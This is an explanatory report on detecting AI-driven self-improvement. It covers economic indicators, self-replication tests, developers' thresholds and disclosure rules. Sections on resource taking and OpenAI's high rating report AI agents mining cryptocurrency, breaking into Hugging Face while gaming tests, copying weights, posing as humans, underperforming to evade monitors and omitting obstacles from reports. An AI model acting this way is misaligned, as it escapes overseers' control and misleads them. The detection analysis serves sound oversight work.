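Most of the tracker's indicators describe what has already happened, but interest rates also depend on what people expect. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation). Chow and colleagues, whose 2025 paper the lab cites, formalise this argument. In its simplest form:

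*r* = δ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Very productive capital would also raise rates directly, because companies would pay more to borrow.

The size of the effect depends on how likely investors think rapid growth is. Suppose γ is 1 and consumption normally grows by 2% a year. If investors were certain it would grow by 20% a year for the next decade, the ten-year real rate would rise by 18 percentage points. If they thought the probability was 50%, the rate would rise by about 5.4 points, and at 10% it would rise by only 0.9. The effect is less than proportional because a bond's payout is worth little to people who have become rich. The effect of a moderate belief in explosive growth could therefore be hard to distinguish from that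 of government borrowing or central bank policy.

The tracker uses yields on inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds. The lab calls these yields elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. Even a clear rise would be ambiguous, because companies borrowing to build data centres would push rates up in an ordinary investment boom. Fear of a catastrophe could also raise them, since people who don't expect to be alive in ten years have little reason to save.

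The main objection to using interest rates as a test is that they reflect only what investors believe, and investors may be wrong about AI. Traders who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates, and enough such bets would correct the error, but there are reasons not to make them. A trader might have to keep a losing position open for years. The bet would also pay off just when growth had made extra money less valuable, or after a disaster in which nobody could spend it. Low rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence that it won't happen.

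Nordhaus wrote in a 2017 draft that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. That doesn't seem to follow from his model, in which each unit of capital eventually produces more every year. The tracker's opposite assumption, that rates rise as growth accelerates, is more convincing.

### Would the statistics move in time?

A self-improvement loop inside a laboratory could run for months before national statistics changed. Statisticians publish output figures after each quarter ends and then revise them, and the tracker averages its data over a year. If growth suddenly doubled from 2% to 4%, the one-year average three months later would be only 2.5%.

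The companies are also too small for their research to show up directly in world output. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue is about 0.1% of world output, so if it doubled in a year, it would add at most 0.1% to the total. In the published version of his paper, Nordhaus says his tests can give early warning. They might warn of world growth passing 20% a year, but not of a self-improvement loop in software.

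Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, also writes that relying on lagging indicators is too risky for society. One of the lab's other projects uses monthly payroll records, which arrive much sooner than most national accounts. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Other researchers dispute the cause, and some find that remote work can explain similar patterns. Even if AI is responsible, these figures measure how employers use it, not whether it is improving itself.

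Defenders of the economic tests can reply that a self-improvement loop that leaves no economic trace may matter less than people claim. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, makes the related point in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Jack Clark expects AI to keep improving very quickly but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think.

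The reply is reasonable for claims about jobs or living standards but much weaker for claims about danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need customers, and a developer could build a system that was far better at hacking long before it had any measurable effect on GDP.

### The case for and against explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Anthropic's most extreme scenario is milder, with GDP growing at more than seven times its current pace (roughly 15% a year if that pace is 2%) and nearly 14% of workers losing their jobs to AI.

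Growth in the world economy sped up over most of the past 10,000 years because higher output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas. That feedback weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. The historical argument for AI-driven growth is that AI workers could restore the feedback, because companies can use higher output to add more of them.

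Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review of this argument, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, identifies three reasons to expect explosive growth if AI can replace most human labour. First, a workforce that can grow along with output restores increasing returns to scale, so doubling the inputs more than doubles output once new ideas are included. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would raise output even without a lasting feedback loop.

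In an invented example, the hardware for one AI worker costs $50,000, and the worker produces $50,000 of output a year after running costs. Reinvesting 30% of that output in more hardware would increase the AI workforce by 30% a year, making it more than ten times as large after nine years. This assumes that each added worker is as productive as the first, which would stop being true if energy, materials or labor for tasks that only people can do became scarce.

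Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, including regulation, the difficulty of aligning AI with human intentions, bottlenecks in production and slow automation. They think most of these are unlikely to prevent explosive growth on their own, but they conclude that such growth is only plausible and that high confidence isn't justified. They are particularly unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth, how much superhuman abilities would be worth and how quickly automation could happen.

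Bottlenecks are the same problem as a low elasticity in Nordhaus's model. Tasks that only people can do eventually limit output, but the limit could still be many times today's level, so the speed of automation matters too. If AI raised output tenfold in eight years, growth would average about 33% a year and count as explosive, even if it then stopped. Over 20 years, the same rise would average about 12% a year, too slow to count as explosive.

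## AI systems that take resources without permission

A single AI system could take a useful amount of computing power without any visible effect on economic statistics, or even on the industry's electricity use. Suppose it obtained 1,000 accelerators and ran them for a year. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would use about 12 gigawatt-hours, as much as the world's data centres use in about 13 minutes. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $48,000 a day, or about $17.5 million a year.

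Whether anyone noticed would depend on the total they compared this with. The last two totals in the table are invented.

| Total | Size | Share taken by the 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| World data-centre electricity, 2025 | 485 TWh | 0.0025% |
| OpenAI's planned compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.035% |
| IT power of a site like Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 0.15% |
| One research team's compute budget | $20 million | 88% |
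| A start-up's cloud bill | $1 million | 1,750% |

National electricity figures are far too imprecise to show a change this small. A start-up would probably notice the extra use on its bill within days, but at a leading developer the same use would stand out only in the records of a particular team, account or job.

### What a system would need to keep itself running

To keep running without its operators' support, an AI system would need computing power, the money or credentials to get more, a copy of its own weights, and access that lasts after someone tries to cut it off. It could misuse resources without having all four. For example, an agent inside a developer's cluster already runs on the developer's chips, so it could divert them to another purpose without copying itself.

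The UK government's AI Security Institute has run the longest series of tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills needed for self-replication. Some require a model to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

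The tasks are simplified and run in a controlled setting, and the average covers stages of very different difficulty. The best models did well at obtaining compute and money but struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and keep access to it. Outside a laboratory, a system would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. But with ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 75%, so it matters a great deal whether defenders notice the failures.

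Newer models have improved most at the stages where the 2025 models were weak. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., May 2026), from the research group Palisade Research, tested several generations of models. Each agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer queries. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs where the model refused the task.

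| Model | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Copy answered queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three models could break in. The success rate rose more than thirteenfold from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, almost entirely because the models got better at the ordinary engineering that follows a break-in, such as moving a large model and getting it to run. OpenAI's models improved from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The 33% excludes the runs in which GPT-5.4 refused, which were more than half of its total. Counting those as failures would lower its rate to 15%.

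The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model called Qwen. Some Qwen models copied themselves. The most successful, which fits on a single accelerator, did so in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single human prompt.

The researchers had made this much easier than it would be on the open internet. They provided servers that had suitable chips, gave each one a simple flaw and no defences, told the agent where to find the next one, and instructed it to replicate. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the result more as a sign of how hacking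 tools are developing than as AI escaping control.

A system that can copy itself may still die out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that could fund and maintain themselves, states that they survive only if new copies start faster than defenders remove existing ones. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days. If defenders remove a copy after five days on average, each copy starts an average of half a new one, and the population shrinks. If they take 20 days, each copy starts two, and the population grows. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade tests, but that excludes the time needed to find a suitable server, so it is a poor estimate of the real interval between copies.

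Copies on rented hardware would also need income. Running a small model on one accelerator at $1 to $2 an hour would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A frontier model would need much more hardware, and would first have to copy its weights from its developer's servers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud computing, and that agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape control. The second judgement has looked weaker since July, when OpenAI's agents kept up a break-in for days, though on computing power that OpenAI supplied.

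All of these tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to. The UK AI Security Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which over half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational pressure. Both results can be right, because such behaviour seems to depend heavily on the situation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of it.

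### What agents have taken so far

The clearest report of an agent taking computing power comes from a team linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team used reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. During training, the agent used some of the team's assigned GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Its task instructions did not include either action, and it did not need them to complete the tasks.

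Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Nothing in the training results had alerted the team, which first treated the traffic as an ordinary security problem, such as a bad setting or an outside attacker. The traffic kept returning at irregular intervals. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

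There is fairly good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but little evidence about why. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which suggests that the agent was seeking resources. It could also have stumbled on mining while trying many different actions. The account of the incident doesn't give the amount of GPU time used or explain what happened to any coins, and either detail would help to judge how purposeful the mining was.

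AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they collected 14 credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also pooled the computing power of test runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI had approved and paid for all of those runs, so the pooling may not have changed its bill.

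Several people saw signs of the problem before anyone understood it:

| Date in 2026 | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet | Those who led the July response did not grasp its significance |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity caused an internal service to fail | The security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service |
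| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | The tests continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators linked the two incidents | OpenAI went public the next day |

The outage on 4 July was a sign of runaway resource use. The security team responded within a day, but treated it as a problem with one service rather than with the agents. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) likewise reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

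According to OpenAI, the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to look for credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, since almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire such things. But the agents' goal was a higher test score, and the break-in did not raise it.

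In most of the other cases confirmed in 2026, agents gained access to systems rather than computing power or money. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The company blamed badly configured tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes a similar case at Meta, where a testing firm had mistakenly given a model internet access. It also reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that may have been affected by its agents.

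### Malfunctions and thefts that look alike on a bill

An agent can run up a large bill without trying to acquire anything. The security firm Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to a paid service in under an hour. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that the incident cost about as much as renting 1,000 accelerators for a day and disrupted the company's transactions.

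People also steal access to AI models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who used stolen keys to run up nearly $1 million in charges in less than eight hours. Another attacker used a key belonging to METR for about three weeks. METR estimated the credits were worth $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that criminals have also built agents that take over other people's AI models and install mining software. Such an agent may work without supervision, but its operators planned the theft.

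| Case | Cost | Duration | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | Nearly $1 million | Under 8 hours | About $125,000 |
| Accounting agent in a loop | About $50,000 | Under 1 hour | Over $50,000 |
| 1,000 rented accelerators (hypothetical) | $17.5 million | 1 year | $2,000 |
| METR's stolen key | About $600,000 | About 3 weeks | About $1,200 |

The harmless malfunction cost 25 times as much per hour as the hypothetical rogue system, so the size and speed of spending are poor guides to intent. An investigator has to look at what the agent did.

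An agent stuck in a loop usually repeats nearly the same action until its budget runs out, while an agent pursuing a goal tends to try another approach when one fails. OpenAI's agents, for example, found new ways onto the internet after the security team rebuilt the service. It also helps to check whether the resources were useful for the assigned task. The accounting agent's calls were presumably part of its job, but cryptocurrency was useless for ROME's task.

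Neither test is conclusive, because a confused agent can try many different things at random and a purposeful one can repeat a step that works. The right response still depends on which kind of agent it is. A company can fix a loop by adding a limit, but an agent that looks for ways around limits needs changes to its training and much closer isolation.

### Budgets, alerts and job logs

A budget or quota is the simplest protection because it limits the damage even if nobody is watching. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* reports advice from Forcepoint, a data security company, to set a separate budget for each access key, user and team, and to add "circuit breakers" that halt an agent when its costs start to multiply. Forcepoint has a commercial interest in the problem, but its advice fits the recorded cases. A limit of $500 a day would have capped the accounting agent's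 waste at 1% of the actual amount.

Limits on individual agents don't guarantee a safe total. If a hypothetical company lets each of its 200 agents spend $500 a day, together they can spend $100,000 a day, twice the rent of the 1,000 accelerators. The agents at OpenAI pooled their work, so a company also needs a limit for the whole group. Tight limits will sometimes halt a legitimate job that turns out to be larger than planned, and staff who often run into them may ask for limits too high to protect anything.

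An alert notifies someone but leaves the work running. Fast and slow losses need different alerts. An alert set at $10,000 an hour would have caught the accounting agent within about 12 minutes, but it would never catch the 1,000 accelerators, which cost $2,000 an hour. An alert set at $100,000 in total spending would catch them in just over two days.

Most alerts will be false because unauthorised use is rare. Suppose a cloud provider watches 100,000 accounts, ten of which have an agent using resources without permission. If its alert catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff will receive about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would reduce this to about ten false alarms and eight real ones. A good second check is to ask which person approved the work, but it requires a reliable record of approvals.

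Someone also has to link the alert to the agent. Jyotika Singh, a researcher at Forcepoint, says that security staff rarely look at cloud bills and finance staff rarely examine how agents work. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when the people responding to the outage did not understand what colleagues had seen in May.

A bill is little help in detecting an agent that diverts chips the company already owns or has reserved, since the company pays for them either way. The cluster's job logs are more useful, because engineers know roughly how much work a healthy job completes per hour. If a training run that normally completes 100 steps an hour completes only 90, a tenth of its capacity may be going elsewhere. A faulty chip or a slow network could also cause this slowdown, so engineers would have to check what the chips were running.

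Air and colleagues list signs that a self-copying agent would leave in such records, including large file transfers, new programs for running models, unusual GPU activity and network scans. Most of these signs would also appear in normal work, because AI companies move large models between servers and start them up every day. Detection is also slow compared with copying. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the researchers cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. That median comes from a 2024 report and covers ordinary break-ins, but even detection ten times as fast would still take a day.

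In the two best-documented cases, no single kind of record would have been enough to show what happened. ROME's developers needed both the firewall's alerts and their own training logs, and the full extent of July's events became clear only when OpenAI and Hugging Face combined the findings of their investigations.

### Identity checks

Cloud and payment companies can make it harder for an AI system to become a customer by requiring proof that a real person or business is behind the account. These checks apply to obtaining compute and money, the stage where the 2025 models did best, but they may be becoming less effective. According to The Indian Express, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that an agent in one of its security tests had invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for harmful code. The attempt failed, and a cloud provider's checks are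 presumably stricter than a stranger's, but it shows that an agent may try this kind of deception without being told to.

A more basic limitation is that checks on new customers miss AI systems that use existing access. ROME ran on servers that its developers had already set up, and OpenAI's agents used real people's credentials, so neither case required a new account. A person who knowingly rented servers on behalf of an AI system could also pass the check without lying. The check can wrongly flag genuine customers, such as a new company that has few documents and suddenly needs many chips.

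Checking the identity of each agent would help more with misuse of existing accounts. If 50 agents and three engineers share one access key, a usage log can show that somebody spent $50,000 but not who. If each agent has its own key, staff can trace the spending to one agent and one task, then cancel that agent's access without stopping the other 49. According to Biometric Update, organisations are starting to manage such machine identities alongside human ones. If someone steals a key, the log will still list the wrong party, so an agent's key can help staff decide where to look but doesn't prove who acted.

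### Incident reports

One company's report can reveal parts of an incident that another company cannot see. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's alert came three days later, and OpenAI connected the two events a day after that. A direct channel between their security teams might have shortened this delay, during which the agents were extending their access to OpenAI's own research systems.

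A useful report on a case involving computing power would give the chip-hours or dollars used, the time between the first sign and its explanation, and the reason for thinking an agent was responsible. Without an amount, readers can't tell whether ROME's mining was brief and minor or a serious diversion of the team's hardware. Reports should also separate loops and misconfigured tests from deliberate attempts to get around a restriction, because a combined total would mostly measure how many companies use agents.

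Even careful reports cover only the cases that a company recognises. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old test runs, and a company that never looked would have had none to report. A rise in reported incidents may therefore come from more searching, and readers can't rule this out unless companies also publish how many runs they reviewed. Anthropic did, and found about one case per 47,000 runs.

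## Thresholds, disclosure and who gets to see the data

The large AI developers have written down in advance what they will do if AI begins to speed up their own research. Each promise is tied to a threshold, which is a level of capability or a pace of progress that obliges the company to act. At present, each company does most of the measuring itself.

### The written thresholds

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reaches its threshold when it makes two years' worth of progress in one year and can attribute the acceleration to AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two levels. The table lists them as they appear in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

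| Threshold | What crosses it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early warning | Two years of progress in one, attributable to AI | A fresh assessment of the risk from automated research in Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
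| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger protection of model weights, and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger protection still, and a safety case |

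A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

These thresholds are far apart. A company whose pace of progress had tripled because of AI would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level doesn't mention pace, so OpenAI can test a model against it before the model has affected research.

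OpenAI's handling of hacking ability gives some idea of what a Critical rating leads to. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it acted before it was sure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, required alignment tests before staff could use it, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. On 3 September it released Astra, which it had by then rated Critical.

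The rating therefore led to a partial pause and a release within a month. Self-improvement might call for a different response, since much of the danger would come from the company's own use of the model, which delaying the release does not prevent.

### Anthropic's approach to its line

In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In an amended S-1 filed before its November listing, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the tests of adequacy and parity, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR also thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed it.

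The filing seems to be moderately good evidence that Anthropic's own estimate was close to the threshold. "Imminently" is an unusually specific word for a list of risks, and the people who chose it had access to figures that METR could not publish. The evidence is not stronger because companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to include remote ones. A warning of very fast progress may even attract some investors.

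The statements also conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's private central estimate in August was just below a factor of 2. If the true figure was about 1.9 and rising slowly, both "no sustained doubling" in September and "may imminently meet" in November were correct. The measurements are too imprecise to show whether the company is just below or just above the threshold, because METR's interval for the benchmark speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

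### OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, below High. Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at that level. This doesn't show when OpenAI first had a model this capable, because it excludes unreleased models.

OpenAI uses some of its self-improvement tests to assess the High level and reports the others for information. The card also lists a separate group of Critical-level tests for biological and cybersecurity risks, but not for self-improvement. This gap matters more once a model has reached High, because evaluators then need to know how far it is from Critical, and tests designed to detect a good research assistant may not distinguish one from a superhuman research scientist.

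The rating came about ten weeks after OpenAI announced its automated research intern. OpenAI's research staff had already relied heavily on agents over the summer, yet the company did not rate the Astra it released in September as High. This is consistent if the agents then worked at the level of an intern rather than a mid-career engineer. But OpenAI alone judged where one level ends and the other begins.

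A High rating is also more trustworthy than a lower one, because a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the highlights of the later card, which include more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested. The model is also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. None of this shows that either new model held back on the self-improvement tests, but it makes a low score weaker evidence than it used to be.

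Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A research manager who relies on such reports could believe that a line of experiments is going better than it is. A company that uses them to estimate its own acceleration could overestimate it.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model is High instead of dodging the question. He notes that the company increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but he doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most, because he thinks chain-of-thought monitoring has lost or will soon lose most of its value. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, describes protections that don't depend on the chain of thought. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break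 out of the isolated systems. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it is released to customers.

OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. They may not slow a self-improvement loop as much, because researchers can start using a model once it passes the first of those two reviews.

### Attribution and delay

Applying Anthropic's threshold requires someone to determine how much of a speed-up AI caused, and a modest change in that estimate can move the company across the threshold. The table shows the speed-up attributable to AI, given the total speed-up and the share of the increase that AI caused. For example, if the total is 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up attributable to AI is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.72.

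| Total speed-up | AI caused 50% of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.25 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

METR's central estimates, a benchmark speed-up of 1.9 and an AI share of about 80%, put Anthropic below the threshold. At the top of METR's interval for the speed-up, Anthropic is above the threshold unless AI caused only slightly more than half of the increase. The first two columns show how much the result depends on METR's uncertain 80% figure.

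The method of division matters too. With a total of 2.25, taking 80% of the increase above 1 gives exactly 2. Taking 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, the usual way of separating chips from software, gives 2.25^0.8, or 1.91. Neither method is wrong, so a company that has not chosen between them in advance can choose after seeing the results.

Such a threshold is also crossed late. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15.5 points a year, about Anthropic's old rate, and the pace suddenly doubles. After three months, the index is only 3.9 points above its old trend. The gap would take about five months to clearly exceed the short-lived jump of almost six points at Mythos Preview, and by then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in ten months. If the pace had quadrupled instead, the gap would exceed that jump within two months, so the delay is longest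 for speed-ups near the threshold.

The company can respond sooner if its rule applies as soon as it cannot rule out a doubling. Given METR's estimate and interval, that rule would apply now, but a rule that required confidence in a doubling would not, and neither would one based on the central estimate. OpenAI used the "cannot rule out" standard for Astra's hacking ability in August. This standard causes more false alarms, but a false alarm is far less disruptive when the response is tighter security and closer monitoring than when it is a halt to all training.

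### A threshold without a cause

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, proposed a threshold that avoids the problem of attribution. Under this threshold, a company has automated most of its internal research and engineering if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government.

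If output is roughly proportional to staff, the company crosses this line when AI more than doubles what its staff produce. Kwa's central guess of a 2.5-fold gain would put Anthropic past it, while Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold gain would not. The test removes one uncertainty, but how much AI helps is still uncertain. Managers can understand the test without a statistical model, and a company could check part of it by having a few teams work without agents for a month.

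The workshop's second threshold, which concerns danger more directly, applies when AI agents could quickly improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level, for instance within a year, with little computing power and only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues stress that they are highly uncertain whether this will ever happen. They also describe both thresholds as communication tools, and neither is binding.

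Even so, the thresholds come with deadlines for safeguards. Before the first threshold, developers should have tools that detect agents using large amounts of compute for unapproved purposes, such as unauthorised training runs. Before the second, they should be able to protect their software from theft by well-funded attackers and by the AI systems themselves. Clymer and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that most such practices take over two years to prepare. If Anthropic reached the first threshold in the autumn of 2026, it had about 18 months from that estimate to prepare. This is a good reason to set warning lines low enough that they are crossed before anything dangerous happens.

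### What thresholds are good for

Without a threshold set in advance, even an imperfect one, a company usually has to decide under pressure. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the levels in it, so it could decide how to respond to a dangerous capability without a product launch depending on the decision. A company can still rewrite its policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient, but it has to do so in public.

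A published threshold also gives outsiders something to check. METR could criticise Anthropic for writing "not yet by a factor of 2" only because the policy had made 2 an important number. Without the policy, Anthropic might not have given an estimate.

Despite the delay, measuring the pace of research also has an advantage over testing a model's skills. A skill test detects only the abilities its designers thought to include, while the pace of research will also reflect a speedup from an unexpected source, perhaps a thousand mediocre agents sharing their results.

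There is some evidence that internal rules can restrain a company. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a model that did poorly on instruction-following tests, used outside tools without permission and was not honest with testers about what it had done. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but cancelled the release, presumably losing substantial sales. That decision concerned the model's behaviour, and a self-improvement threshold would be harder to enforce, because a company that stopped using its best model for research would give up the advantage it hoped to gain over its rivals, and few outsiders would know if it didn't stop.

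### What outsiders can see

Dean Ball's earlier essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300. The difference is enormous to the driver, but the bystander just sees two very fast cars. Ball expects AI research to be automated almost entirely out of public view, so people could miss an acceleration even if they followed every product launch.

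Voluntary reports give outsiders some of the data. OpenAI's data on agent use and Anthropic's automation index are far more informative than anything either company published a year earlier. But each company chose its own measures, so nobody can compare the two, and either could stop publishing at any time. OpenAI itself wants the law to require AI companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

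Outside evaluators can see much more. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic and produced the best public estimate of any company's acceleration, despite the redactions. But the estimate covered one company over one period, and METR needed an invitation. A permanently embedded evaluator could repeat the measurement after every new model and notice when the company changed its method. Because it would still be there when a threshold was reached, it could also check whether the company took the action it had promised. However, an evaluator that depends on a company for access, and whose staff work beside the company's researchers for years, may become reluctant to criticise it. A legal right of access and funding from outside the company would each reduce this risk.

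Existing laws touch on this subject but don't address it directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. This makes a voluntary threshold closer to a legal duty, but the developer still sets the threshold, may change it if it publishes its reasons, and faces a fine that is tiny compared with its revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers would not have to report a steady doubling of research speed under this rule, because it isn't an incident.

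In the European Union, developers that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to give the AI Office a report on a high-risk model's dangers before they put it on the market. The reports can contain details that companies would never publish. But a developer may use a model for research for months before selling access to it, and a model like GPT-6.1 Astra may never go on sale, so the AI Office may get the report late or not at all. Neither these rules nor those on compute and energy require a company to report how much AI is speeding up its research.

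Courts could also impose oversight. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A court order could be much stronger than any reporting duty, but it would apply to only one company, and judges would have to decide what independent oversight means without a standard to follow.

### What a reporting duty should cover

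Sarma and colleagues looked for policies that would work reasonably well however quickly AI research becomes automated. This is sensible because better data may not settle the argument about speed for some time. A reporting duty fits this aim well, since companies will have spent some staff time on the reports if progress is slow, but the reports may be the only warning governments get if it is fast.

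RAND's researchers found gaps in company reporting. The hardest to fill, and probably the most important, is how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated. Suppose AI systems proposed one of a company's ten most valuable training improvements one year and six of the ten the next. The company would have strong evidence that AI had moved from carrying out research to originating it, even if the share of AI-written code had stayed at 90%. Staff may disagree about where an idea began, so a company would need to record each idea's origin at the time.

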